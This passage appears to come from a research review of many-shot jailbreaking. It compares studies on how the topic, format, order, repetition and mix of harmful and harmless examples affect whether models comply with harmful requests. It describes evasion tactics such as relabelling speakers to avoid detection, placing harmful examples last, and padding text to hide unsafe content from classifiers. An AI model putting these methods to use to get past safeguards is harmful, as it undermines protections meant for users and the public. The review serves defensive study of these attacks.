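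Anil and colleagues used a toy model to show how a power law could arise. In the model, one part of the network averages a signal from each example, and the expected success rate is a fixed limit plus a correction that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. The average signal sets the limit, and the size of the correction depends on how much the signals vary. Differences among the examples therefore matter less as n grows, and the final effect depends on what the examples have in common. Identical copies don't vary, so the first copy should have nearly the full effect. The researchers did not test the toy model, but the repetition experiments described below are relevant to this prediction.

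### Examples from other topics

An attacker who wants dangerous information may have no examples of answers that contain it. Anil and colleagues therefore tested whether examples on other topics would work. They kept the target queries in the deception category and changed the source of the examples. The attack failed when all the examples came from the discrimination category, but it worked about as well as the ordinary attack when they came from every category except deception.

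Both sets agree in behaviour, because every example shows an assistant fully answering a harmful request. The discrimination set also agrees in topic, yet it was much less effective, so not every kind of agreement makes examples stronger. The Bayesian account can explain this result. A prompt full of prejudiced answers fits an assistant that will answer anything, but it fits equally well an assistant that is prejudiced and otherwise careful. Adding examples about weapons and drugs rules out the second possibility, so varying the topic makes it clearer which behaviour the examples share.

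However, the test may not separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the answers' form. The researchers print one sample from each category. The discrimination sample is a request for an argument, answered with an essay, while the others are requests for instructions, answered with numbered steps. If these samples are typical, the discrimination examples may have failed because they demonstrated the wrong kind of answer for a question about deception. A set drawn only from the regulated-goods category would have kept the topic narrow without changing the form.

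Matching the target's topic seems to help somewhat. When Anil and colleagues repeated the broad version of the test on all four categories, leaving out the target's own category weakened the attack in most categories, although success still rose steadily with the number of examples. A separate group within the team used its own code to run the attack on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of 200 requests to Claude 2.0, compared with 2% for the best other method HarmBench's developers had tried on that model. Drawing all the examples from one category increased success further, especially when there were few examples, but the researchers wrote that this "neither makes nor breaks the attack".

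Even that gain may be due to repetition rather than topic. HarmBench has too few requests in each category to fill a long prompt, so the group allowed repeats in the single-category prompts.

These results suggest that agreement in behaviour matters more than agreement in topic. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* supports this, reporting higher success when the examples covered more categories of harm. A narrow set of examples can still work well if its topic matches that of the target request.

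### Changes of format

A developer could try to detect the attack by looking for a long run of turns labelled as user and assistant. Anil and colleagues tested three ways to avoid such detection on the insult task: swapping the two labels, translating them into another language, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". All three changed the intercept but barely changed the slope. They also seemed to make the attack slightly stronger. The researchers think this may be because the new layouts look less like the conversations used in safety training.

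Measurements inside a model suggest how it processes unfamiliar speaker labels. The researchers found the direction in the model's internal state that separates the user's label from the assistant's. They then replaced the labels with unrelated words, such as two fruit names. Over the first few exchanges, the internal representation of each word moved towards that of the speaker it stood for.

This is good evidence that examples can work in a layout that safety training didn't cover. But each prompt used its new layout from beginning to end, so the result doesn't show whether agreement in format matters. Testing that would require prompts that mix several layouts, with the same insults throughout.

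### Single topics in longer prompts

Kim and colleagues filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of material and measured how often Llama and Qwen models complied with 50 harmful requests. They had chosen requests that models refused when asked directly. They ran each condition five times with the examples in different orders, and GPT-4o judged the answers. With 50 requests, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points in either direction.

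They found no consistent advantage for a varied set of harmful examples over sets from a single topic, and concluded that topic has little influence. But their results at full length differ considerably between topics:

| Examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied topics | 86.6% | 14.2% | 84.8% |
| Adult content | 88.8% | 57.2% | 78.0% |
| Crime | 84.4% | 63.2% | 100% |
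| Cybersecurity | 95.6% | 67.6% | 98.0% |
| Discrimination | 73.2% | 32.0% | 42.8% |
| Privacy | 85.2% | 64.0% | 89.2% |
| Psychological harm | 46.0% | 72.0% | 98.5% |

Discrimination was the weakest single topic on two of the three models and the second weakest on the third. Anil and colleagues had used the same category for their narrow set, so their attack may have failed partly because examples of discrimination are poor at eliciting other kinds of harm, rather than because the set was narrow.

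The two experiments also test different things. Anil and colleagues removed the target's topic from the examples, whereas Kim and colleagues averaged results over 50 requests whose topics might or might not match a given set. Kim and colleagues' single-topic sets also contained 804 to 1,022 short examples, while the varied set contained 512 longer ones. The larger number of examples could explain why every single-topic set beat the varied one on Qwen2.5-14B.

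Kim and colleagues suggest that the source of the examples explains the disagreement, though neither group tested this. Kim's group used public datasets, which developers may already have used to train the model, while Anil's group generated new examples. If the attack depends on unfamiliar harmful content, variety would help only when the examples are new to the model.

### Harmless examples and a malicious instruction

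More surprisingly, harmless examples often worked better than harmful ones. The table shows success rates for Llama-3.1-70B. The mixed set was half harmful and half harmless.

| Number of examples | Harmful | Mixed | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.9% | 31.5% | 83.0% |
| 8 | 4.0% | 29.0% | 89.5% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 2.0% | 33.0% |
| 512 | 84.8% | 67.7% | 33.1% |

All these prompts began by telling the model that its safety rules no longer applied. With this instruction alone, the model complied with 3% of the requests. Adding one harmless exchange of about 250 tokens raised this to 83%, and a prompt that short can't have worked because of its length. A more likely explanation is that an ordinary exchange made the model more inclined to follow the malicious instruction, while harmful exchanges made it more cautious. In prompts with 8 to 256 examples, the harmful ones mostly interfered with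 a jailbreak that was already close to working.

At 512 examples the order reverses, and the attack succeeds more often as the share of harmful examples rises. Kim and colleagues write that harmless examples did better on the Llama models at all lengths, but in their figures for the 70B model, harmful examples did better from 128 examples upwards.

They also ran the varied harmful examples with an ordinary instruction to be helpful. Llama-3.1-70B complied with at most 6% of the requests when given up to 256 examples, but with 78% when given 512. At 512 examples, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 92% and Qwen2.5-14B with 22%, while the two smaller Llama models stayed at zero. Harmful examples can therefore jailbreak some models without a malicious instruction, though only near the limit of what the model can read. There is no comparison with 512 harmless examples under the same ordinary instruction,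 so the finding that harmless examples work as well as harmful ones applies only to prompts that already contain a jailbreak.

Safety training probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Kim and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B before its instruction tuning, and that version did respond more to harmful examples than to harmless ones. They note that Llama 3.1's developers reported training it to resist many-shot jailbreaking. The tuned model may still be able to extract the shared behaviour from harmful examples, but respond to a run of them by refusing.

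### Is length enough?

Kim and colleagues conclude that the length of the prompt matters more than its contents. To separate prompt length from the number of examples, they built sets with examples of about 1,024, 256 and 64 tokens. At the full 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B complied with 88%, 85% and 80% of the requests, even though the prompt with the shortest examples had 16 times as many as the prompt with the longest. This supports their conclusion for very long prompts.

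It doesn't hold for shorter ones. At about 8,000 tokens, 8 long examples gave 6%, 32 medium ones 2%, and 128 short ones 68%, so the number or size of the examples made a large difference even when the total length was the same.

Content also mattered at full length. Llama-3.1-70B complied with 95% of the requests when mock-Latin placeholder text filled the prompt, but with only 15% when essays by the investor Paul Graham did. The two prompts were the same length, so length alone can't explain the 80-point gap. The same essays had produced 91% compliance at about 8,000 tokens.

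The highest figures also need some caution, because the judge was told to decide mainly whether the model had accepted or rejected the request. A model close to its limit may produce confused text that is neither a refusal nor a useful answer, and the judge could count this as acceptance. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) warns that, with many-shot prompts, a degraded model can also repeat harmful material from the examples, which a judge can count as a new harmful answer.

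Other work confirms that prompt length can change refusal rates, but not always in the attacker's favour. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) gave agents harmful tasks and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, though the paper gives two different final figures, 10% in the abstract and about half the starting value in the results section. GPT-5's rate stayed high throughout. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast also became much worse at harmless tasks, so some of these changes may reflect general confusion.

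*LongGuard* (2026) describes a cleaner way to separate length from content, using classifiers that detect unsafe text. One version of the test surrounds an unsafe passage with harmless filler, and the other repeats the passage to fill the same space. As the text grew from 250 to 32,000 tokens, detection fell from 76% to 25% with filler. Detection with repetition was 9 points higher than with filler at the shortest length and 42 points higher at the longest, which implies a fall of about 18 points. Most of the loss with filler therefore came from the unsafe passage becoming a smaller part of the text.

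If chat models detect harmful requests in a similar way, harmless padding could help an attacker by making the request harder to detect. That would explain why essays and mock Latin worked for Kim and colleagues, although neither demonstrates any behaviour. It wouldn't explain why harmful examples work, since they make a prompt more obviously harmful.

### One example repeated

Repeating a single example gives perfect agreement in behaviour, topic and format, so if agreement were all that mattered, no other set of examples should work better. Kim and colleagues tested this by filling prompts with copies of one exchange, an attack they call highly efficient because it needs so little material. The table compares this attack with varied harmful examples, again with the malicious instruction.

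| Model | 32 varied | 32 copies | 512 varied | 512 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 20.0% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 32.8% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.0% | 21.2% | 84.8% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0% | 14.0% | 86.6% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33.6% | 8.4% | 14.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31.6% | 4.4% | 31.1% | 0.8% |

Copies did better than varied examples mainly on the Llama models, and mostly at moderate lengths. On Gemini 1.5 Pro and the larger Qwen models, copies were generally no better and often much worse. The largest difference was on Qwen2.5-7B, where 512 varied examples succeeded 87% of the time and 512 copies succeeded 4% of the time. Results for copies also depended heavily on which exchange the researchers repeated. On Llama-3.1-70B with 512 copies, the standard deviation across the five runs was 26 points.

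The advantage of repeated copies over varied harmful examples on the Llama models is poor evidence that agreement in harmful behaviour matters, because copies of a harmless exchange usually did as well or better. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 33% of the requests after 32 copies of a harmful exchange and 36% after 32 copies of a harmless one. It complied with 44% after essays of about the same total length, which contained no exchanges, and 21% after mock Latin. The copies may have beaten the varied examples only because they contained fewer signs of an attack.

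The results on Qwen and Gemini match the Bayesian account's prediction. After several copies of an example, another copy is to be expected whether or not the assistant is generally abusive, so it provides almost no further evidence about which kind of assistant this is. A new example on a new subject does provide further evidence. On this reading, the most useful examples for an attacker share a behaviour and differ in everything else.

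The results with identical copies also contradict the simplest version of the toy model. With no variation to average out, the success rate should have stayed nearly constant, but on Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 2% with one copy to 33% with 32 and then fell almost to zero. The toy model allows some growth with identical copies, because the examples draw attention away from the start of the prompt, but it doesn't obviously explain the later fall.

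A fair test of repetition would leave out the malicious instruction and compare four prompts of equal length: copies of one harmful exchange, varied harmful exchanges, copies of one harmless exchange, and plain text. If the harmful copies elicit more harmful behaviour than the harmless copies and plain text, the demonstrated behaviour has an effect beyond that of length. If the varied harmful exchanges elicit even more, agreement across different cases has a stronger effect than repetition alone.

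### Replications in 2026

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) confirms that more harmful examples still lead to more harmful answers, at least on unmodified open models. The test used HarmBench, with up to 256 examples and three attempts at each request. On Llama-3.1-8B, harmfulness rose sharply between 8 and 32 examples and then levelled off.

Kim and colleagues had found zero success on the same model over that range, with and without the malicious instruction. The results could differ because three attempts give an attack more chances, because HarmBench includes requests that the model may be less likely to refuse, or because the harmfulness score can count partial answers. The conflict shows that a null result on one set of 50 requests is weak evidence that a model is immune.

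The same experiment included versions of two Qwen models with some weights pruned. Their harmfulness stayed almost flat as the number of examples increased. The paper's title refers to a mechanism shared across types of harm. Such a mechanism would help explain why examples about weapons and drugs can make a model more willing to deceive.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, studied the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They first mapped the states that harmful and harmless requests produce on their own. They then placed between 1 and 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request. With one example, the request's internal state lay among the harmful ones. It moved closer to the harmless ones with each increase in the number of examples, and with 16 it was entirely on the harmless side.

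They interpret the movement as a temporary form of fine-tuning. In simplified notation, their approximation for the shift in the internal state is

shift ≈ (η/N)(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

where N is the number of examples, η is a step size, and gᵢ is the direction in which training on example i would push the state. Examples that push in the same direction reinforce one another and conflicting ones cancel, much as in the Bayesian sum. But because the formula divides by N, it gives the average push. Sixteen equally strong examples that agree would move the state no further than one, unless η grew with N. The formula therefore allows agreement to matter but doesn't explain the steady movement that Chen and colleagues observed. Nor does the experiment show that harmful behaviour caused the movement, since 16 harmless exchanges might also make the final request look more harmless.

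Evidence on newer commercial models is thinner. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that a few harmful exchanges in plain question-and-answer form never succeeded on GPT-5.4. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, 12 harmful examples raised success on that model to 47%, but the attackers had also altered the wording to get past its safeguards. Neither result shows what hundreds of plain examples would do. Neither study repeated the topic-mismatch test or the comparison between copies and varied examples, and the evidence on both still comes from models released in 2023 and 2024.

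## Mixing harmful and harmless examples

In the usual many-shot attack, every example is harmful. Mixing in harmless examples makes the set less uniform and may weaken the attack. Dai and Patel tested this on four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B. In all their examples, the assistant does what the user asks. Some of the requests are harmful, and others are ordinary questions from a public collection of chats. A copy of GPT-OSS-20B with its refusals removed wrote the answers to both, so the two kinds of answer probably differ little in style.

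The target queries were 1,404 harmful requests from three benchmarks. Dai and Patel gave each one to the model twice, with a new random draw of examples each time, which made 2,808 responses per condition. A classifier decided whether each response was a refusal. Their compliance rate is the share of responses that weren't refusals, so a vague or useless answer counts as compliance. With no examples in the prompt, Llama complied with 33.8% of the requests, Gemma with 22.4%, OLMo with 15.7% and GPT-OSS with 10.3%.

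### Three hypotheses

Let N_h be the number of harmful examples and N_b the number of harmless ones. Under the total-count hypothesis, compliance depends only on N_h + N_b, because all the examples teach the model that the assistant follows instructions. Under the harmful-count hypothesis, compliance depends only on N_h, because the model already helps with harmless requests and learns nothing from more examples of this. Under the joint-count hypothesis, compliance depends on both numbers, and a harmless example may raise it less than a harmful one or even lower it.

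Dai and Patel first held the total number of examples fixed, at six values between 4 and 128, and varied the harmful fraction from 0 to 1. Under the total-count hypothesis, compliance should stay the same as the fraction changes. Instead, compliance generally rose with the harmful fraction on Llama, OLMo and Gemma, and the differences were statistically significant at every total. GPT-OSS rarely complied at any fraction, though its small differences were significant at four of the six totals.

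They then replaced the ordinary chats with harmless rewrites that kept the sentence structure of the harmful requests. The hypothesis failed again on the same three models at every total, but on GPT-OSS it no longer failed at any of the six totals.

The failure matters because the assistant complies in all the examples. If that agreement were enough, harmless examples would work as well for an attacker as harmful ones. For three of the models, the content of the requests in the examples clearly also affected the response.

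But when the total number of examples is fixed, a higher harmful fraction also means more harmful examples. Compliance would therefore rise whether the harmless examples weakened the attack, had no effect, or helped it less than the harmful ones did. The harmful-fraction results in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* have the same limitation.

Adding harmless examples to a fixed number of harmful ones is a better test, because compliance falls if the harmless examples dilute the attack, rises if they strengthen it, and stays the same if they have no effect.

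### Dilution and amplification

For this test, Dai and Patel used 8, 16 or 32 harmful examples and varied the number of harmless ones. They then fitted a logistic regression to about 42,000 responses per model:

log-odds of complying = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

A negative β₂ means dilution and a positive one means amplification. The last two columns of the table below show what each coefficient implies for 32 harmless examples, starting from a compliance rate of 50%.

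| Model | β₂ | p-value | Odds multiplied by | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | below 10⁻¹²² | 0.54 | 35% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | below 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 0.50 | 33% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 0.011 | 1.12 | 53% |

For Llama, log(33) is about 3.50. Multiplying this by −0.178 gives −0.62, and e to the power −0.62 is 0.54. This multiplier changes odds of 1 to 1 into 0.54 to 1, a probability of 35%. Dai and Patel do not state the base of their logarithm, so these figures assume the natural logarithm, the usual default in statistics. In base 10, the multiplier would be 0.76 and the final rate 43%.

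In the formula, the first harmless examples have the largest effect. Eight of them would take Llama from 50% to 40%, and the next 24 would take it only to 35%. In the plain Bayesian sum, each harmless example would subtract the same amount from the log-odds. Dai and Patel chose the logarithmic form in advance, so their fit is not evidence that the effect levels off.

OLMo's result suggests that harmless examples have almost no effect on it, not just that the test failed to detect one. Judging from the p-value, 32 harmless examples could plausibly have cut its odds of complying by at most about 9%. The amplification on GPT-OSS is statistically significant but tiny, since 32 harmless examples would raise compliance from its 10.3% baseline to about 11.4%. Dai and Patel guess that GPT-OSS's developers trained it to resist prompts full of harmful examples but not prompts that mix harmful and harmless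 ones.

Mixing in enough harmless examples can make Llama comply with harmful requests less often than it does with no examples at all. With 16 harmful examples and 48 harmless ones, it complied about 23% of the time, some 10 points below that baseline.

Dai and Patel's explanation is that ordinary helpful exchanges strengthen the model's picture of itself as a helpful and harmless assistant. This is slightly puzzling on the Bayesian account, because an assistant willing to do anything would answer an ordinary question much as a careful one would, so the answer provides almost no evidence about which of them is speaking.

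If conversations with a harmful assistant mostly contain harmful requests, a run of ordinary questions makes it less likely that the conversation is with such an assistant. The harmless examples could then dilute the harmful ones because of what the users ask, even though the assistant's behavior never changes.

### Length and the effect of a single harmless exchange

Adding examples also makes the prompt longer. Dai and Patel limited each example to 2,000 characters, so 32 harmless ones could add up to 64,000 characters, or very roughly 16,000 tokens. They controlled for length in their harmless rewrites by cutting them to 1,500 characters to match the harmful examples more closely, but they used these rewrites only when the total number of examples was fixed. This control strengthens the case against the total-count hypothesis but doesn't show whether length contributed to the dilution.

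Padding experiments suggest that the effect of added length could depend on where the extra text goes. Hadeliya and colleagues found that two agents' ability to carry out harmful tasks declined more slowly when random padding came before the task than when it came after. Dai and Patel's harmless examples came first, where padding was less disruptive. Comparing these examples with the same amount of plain text in the same place would show how much the added length contributes.

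Length can't explain a similar effect in experiments that added just one short exchange. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) asked nine commercial models for critical opinions about types of institution, which they often declined to give. All nine gave these opinions less often after first answering a neutral factual question on the same topic. Compliance fell by between 4 and 35 percentage points, and on Claude Haiku 4.5 it fell from 29.8% to 0.3%.

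These requests were contentious rather than dangerous, and the prompts contained no harmful examples. Still, the result shows that a harmless exchange alone can make a model more cautious. It can also make a model less cautious, as it did in Kim and colleagues' experiments when it came after a malicious instruction. Whether harmless material helps or hinders an attacker evidently depends on the model and the rest of the prompt.

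### Order and recency

Dai and Patel also tested the order of the examples, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless ones in five arrangements. Compliance was highest when the harmful examples came last, next to the target query, lower when the order was alternating or random, and lowest when the harmful examples were at the start or in the middle. The gap between the end and the start was widest on Gemma, at 35 points, while order made almost no difference on GPT-OSS. The start and the middle gave nearly the same results, so compliance probably depends on whether there are harmful examples close to the query.

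Order mattered especially when harmful examples were scarce. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, Gemma complied 51% of the time if the harmful ones came last and between 22% and 32% of the time in the other arrangements. It complied 22% of the time with no examples, so in some of those arrangements the 16 harmful examples had almost no effect.

With 48 harmful and 16 harmless examples, alternating them worked slightly better on Gemma than putting all the harmful ones last (72.5% against 68.3%). This probably doesn't contradict the recency effect, because the researchers alternated the two kinds only until one ran out and then added the rest, so the last 32 examples were all harmful. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless, the same procedure ended the prompt with 32 harmless examples, and only the equal mixture alternated throughout.

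The regression on dilution used prompts with the harmful examples at the end. On Llama and Gemma, the harmless examples therefore reduced compliance even when as many as 32 harmful ones came after them. The reduction would probably be larger for an attacker who couldn't control the order.

It is unclear whether the harmful examples work better at the end because they are recent or because they form an unbroken run. A run at the start of the prompt was among the weakest arrangements, so a run alone isn't enough. But the alternating order doesn't separate the two explanations, because it both breaks up the run and moves half of the harmful examples further from the query. Agreement among the last few examples could therefore matter more than agreement across the whole prompt.

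In harmless tasks, the last example can outweigh all the earlier ones. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave small models eight labelled examples and a new item to classify. When all eight examples had the same label and it was wrong for the new item, the models usually chose it anyway. Placing one example with the correct label last raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but placing the same example first had no effect.

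Liu's results also suggest unanimity can matter. On Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight examples had the misleading label and 0% when all eight did. Liu attributes this to the model treating the labels it has seen as the only possible answers. That may not carry over to jailbreaks, where the model isn't choosing from a short list of words.

In *SMMILE* (2025), a test of medical questions with images, accuracy was up to 71 points higher when the example with the same answer as the question came last rather than earlier. Such a large gain suggests that the models were partly copying the most recent answer. A harmful example just before the query could have a similar influence, although complying with a new request takes more than repeating an old answer.

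Other work finds that the effect of order is smaller or disappears on average. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the model's attention gives more weight to later examples, but other components cancel this. Reordering twelve examples therefore left the average result unchanged, although results for individual prompts still shifted considerably. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) reports that the extra weight on recent examples dominates with about three examples and weakens as the number grows.

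Dai and Patel found that order had a strong effect with 64 examples, possibly because they mixed harmful examples with harmless ones. Reordering examples that all teach the same task changes little about what the model sees just before the query, but reordering theirs could put 32 harmless exchanges there instead of 32 harmful ones.

### What training changes

OLMo's developers released versions of the model from several stages of training, so Dai and Patel could test when it began to ignore harmless examples. The first version had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. The second had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. The final version had then gone through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

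| Version of OLMo-3.1-32B | β₂ | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 | below 10⁻³⁸ |
| After preference optimisation | −0.011 | 0.13 |
| Final | −0.012 | 0.11 |

In the first version, harmless examples clearly amplified the attack. Thirty-two of them would multiply the odds of complying by 1.38, which would raise a 50% compliance rate to 58%. The effect disappeared after preference optimisation. Reinforcement learning then lowered compliance overall and did not restore the effect.

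It seems that the early version had a single disposition to be helpful, so examples of an assistant helping with any request made it more likely to help with all requests. Later training separated ordinary helpfulness from compliance with harmful requests.

Dai and Patel call preference optimisation the critical stage, but they tested only one series of models. The training data also changed between stages, so the data could be responsible rather than the method. The result also doesn't explain why harmless examples dilute the attack on Llama and Gemma but have no effect on the finished OLMo.

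### Copying a phrase and copying a behaviour

Examples can also agree in their wording. Dai and Patel tested how much shared wording influences a model, separately from what the examples show the assistant doing. They began every demonstrated answer with a fixed phrase, either "Answer:" or a cheerful offer to help. Llama copied "Answer:" in most of its refusals. It copied the offer of help in 51.5% of its refusals, offering to help before refusing.

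The harmful fraction affected Llama's compliance much more than its copying of the shared format. As the fraction rose from 25% to 75% of 64 examples, Llama's use of "Answer:" stayed between 86% and 92%. Its compliance, measured without the phrase, went from 10.5 points below the rate with no examples to 17 points above it. So Llama can adopt a shared format almost completely from a set of examples that makes it less likely to comply.

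Gemma did the reverse. Its compliance rose by 34 to 42 points over the same range, but it used "Answer:" in fewer than 3% of its responses. It copied the offer of help in about half of the responses where it complied and almost none where it refused. Dai and Patel conclude that when Gemma refuses, the refusal overrides any format it has been shown.

Liu found a similar separation in a sentiment task. When the examples used two-word labels such as "very positive", the models adopted the two-word form whether the examples were all positive, all negative or evenly balanced. They then chose between positive and negative separately.

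Compared with examples that had no fixed opening, the shared offer of help raised compliance by 9 to 16 points on Llama and OLMo but lowered it by 19 to 23 points on Gemma. Dai and Patel suggest that the phrase may have led Gemma to treat the prompt as suspicious or disrupted the way it normally begins an answer. The phrase also expresses willingness, so the gains on the other two models may come from its meaning rather than its repetition.

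### Mixed and contradictory examples

None of these mixtures is contradictory. An assistant that helps with a harmless request and then a harmful one is behaving consistently, because both responses fit a policy of answering everything. The dilution on Llama and Gemma therefore shows that some varied sets are weaker than uniform ones, but not that contradiction weakens a set.

The examples would contradict one another only if the assistant answered some harmful requests and refused others. Even then, the examples could still follow a consistent rule, such as answering every question about fraud and refusing every question about weapons. In the strictest test, researchers would use closely matched requests and choose at random which ones the assistant refuses.

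Such a test could keep 32 harmful examples in fixed positions and fill the remaining places with harmless answers, refusals or plain text of the same length. If refusals reduced compliance more than harmless answers did, contradiction would weaken the attack more than variety. Part of the difference could still arise because each refusal is stronger evidence than a harmless answer that the assistant is careful, as the Bayesian sum predicts.

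The closest existing comparison is a test of defences in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*. Adding five refusals to eight harmful text examples cut the attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B from 53% to 41%, while adding five benign answers cut it to 36%. If contradiction were especially damaging to the attack, the refusals should have reduced its success more than the benign answers did, but the two sets also used different kinds of image.

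A refusal may not push a model towards refusing. Jordan also tested models that had just refused an extreme request on an unrelated topic. The refusal lowered compliance with the next request by 12 to 31 points on five of the nine models. On Claude Opus 5 it raised compliance by 17 points, although a harmless exchange had lowered it by 18. Jordan suggests that a modest request may look reasonable compared with the extreme one the model has just refused. Adding refusals to make a set of examples contradictory could therefore make some models more compliant.

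*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) mixed safe and unsafe behaviour more directly. Each of 100 scenarios gave the model a record of three past actions and a choice of four next steps, two safe and two unsafe. The model was also instructed to stay consistent with the strategy in the record. When all three past actions were safe, none of the 17 models chose an unsafe step more than 8% of the time.

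Models differed sharply when the record mixed safe and unsafe actions. With two safe actions followed by one unsafe action, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose an unsafe step every time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 44% of the time and GPT-5.5 at most 3%. With one safe action followed by two unsafe ones, Sonnet's rate reached 98% and GPT-5.5's reached 76%. Gemini's choices were consistent with following the latest action, and GPT-5.5's with following the majority. For a model that follows the latest action, a mixed record that ends with an unsafe action could be as effective as one with only unsafe actions.

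But the unsafe actions always came last, so their number, their share and their closeness to the decision all increased together. Records that began with unsafe actions and ended with safe ones would distinguish the two rules. Much of the effect also came from the instruction to be consistent. Without it, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe step, even after three unsafe actions in a row.

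## Contradictory rules and poisoned labels

Jiao and colleagues used two harmless tasks to study real contradictions, building sets of examples that no single rule fits. In the operator task, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to work out which. If 8 ? 6 is 14 and 3 ? 5 is 8, the operator is addition. In the vocabulary task, invented words stand for colours and objects, and the model has to infer what one of them means.

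The four models, all from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, had no initial bias toward the right rule. Without examples, they did about as well as guessing. With four to eight correct examples, their accuracy was between 69% and 100%.

### One wrong example

Jiao and colleagues then changed the answer in a single example so that it followed a different rule. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average, and by as much as 58. The losses persisted even when the prompt also contained seven correct examples. They also varied with the position of the corrupted example, although every example carried the same information.

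When the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one on the operator task, the wrong answer followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. A model that dropped the correct operator and guessed between the other two would choose the corrupted one only 50% of the time, so seeing the corrupted rule once clearly made both models more likely to follow it.

A simple majority account predicts far fewer errors. Suppose a model assumes that each example follows the true rule with probability 0.9 and each of the other two rules with probability 0.05. An example is then 18 times as likely under the rule it follows as under either of the others. With three examples of addition and one of multiplication, the odds favour addition by 18², or 324 to 1, and with seven against one they rise to 18⁶, or about 34 million to 1.

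The average loss is closer to what copying would produce. A model that picked one example at random and applied its rule would lose 25 points with four examples, 17 with six and 12.5 with eight. The comparison is rough because a loss of 58 points means some positions had much more influence than others. But the average loss fits Yang and colleagues' finding that some models tend to copy a nearby example instead of combining the evidence in the prompt.

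An attacker can therefore do damage with one planted example, even when it is heavily outnumbered, provided that the model has no prior bias for or against the rule. One honest example could also weaken an attack in which all the other examples are malicious. In both cases, examples that all agree have much more influence than a large majority. However, the largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters, and bigger models may handle a single conflicting example better.

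### How the minority rule reaches the answer

Jiao and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a piece of information in a model's internal state, to look for the two rules at each of the layers through which the model processes text. With one corrupted example in the prompt, the probes found both rules, most prominently in the early and middle layers. This is weaker evidence of competition than it seems, because the probes' training data included prompts in which only one example in four followed the rule. The probes had therefore learned to detect whether a rule was present in the prompt, not whether the model was considering it.

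The logit lens, which converts the state of an intermediate layer into a prediction as if that layer were the last, gives more direct evidence. Neither rule had much probability until the late layers. At the last layer, the correct rule had a probability of 0.53 when all the examples agreed. When one of four examples was corrupted, the correct rule had 0.39 and the corrupted rule had 0.22. The correct rule was therefore less than twice as probable as the corrupted one, although three times as many examples supported it.

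Jiao and colleagues attribute the errors to two groups of attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in early and middle layers, focus on certain positions, and their output changes sharply when the example there is wrong. "Susceptible heads", mostly in late layers, reduce their support for the correct rule when a single example contradicts it.

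Disabling a few of these heads raised accuracy on corrupted prompts, while disabling random heads lowered it. The largest gain was 11% in relative terms, so an accuracy of 60% would rise to about 67%. On Qwen3-4B no combination gained even 2%, and on Llama-3.1-8B the best gained less than 5%. The heads therefore contribute to the problem but account for only a small part of it. The experiments also don't match, because the models could reason step by step in the accuracy tests but had to name the operator at once in the logit lens tests.

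Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, had found a similar pattern in tasks that models already understand. They gave models examples with consistently wrong labels, such as labelling every vegetable as a sport. Correctly and wrongly labelled examples led to similar predictions in the early layers, but the predictions diverged at a certain depth, after which the wrong labels reduced accuracy. On GPT-J, an open model from 2021, accuracy averaged 37% with wrong labels but rose to 48% when they switched off the later layers.

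They traced part of the effect to "false induction heads". When the new item is a vegetable, these heads attend to the labels of earlier vegetables and make those labels more likely. Removing five such heads, about 1% of the total, closed 39% of the accuracy gap between right and wrong examples. Removing five random heads barely helped. When only half of the labels were wrong, removing the same five closed 15% of the gap.

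Both studies find late components that reproduce what the examples show, even though better information is available earlier in the model. That information comes from training in Halawi and colleagues' tasks and from the other examples in Jiao and colleagues' tasks. Neither study tested harmful behaviour, so it is unknown whether the same heads are involved in a jailbreak.

### Random labels and consistently wrong ones

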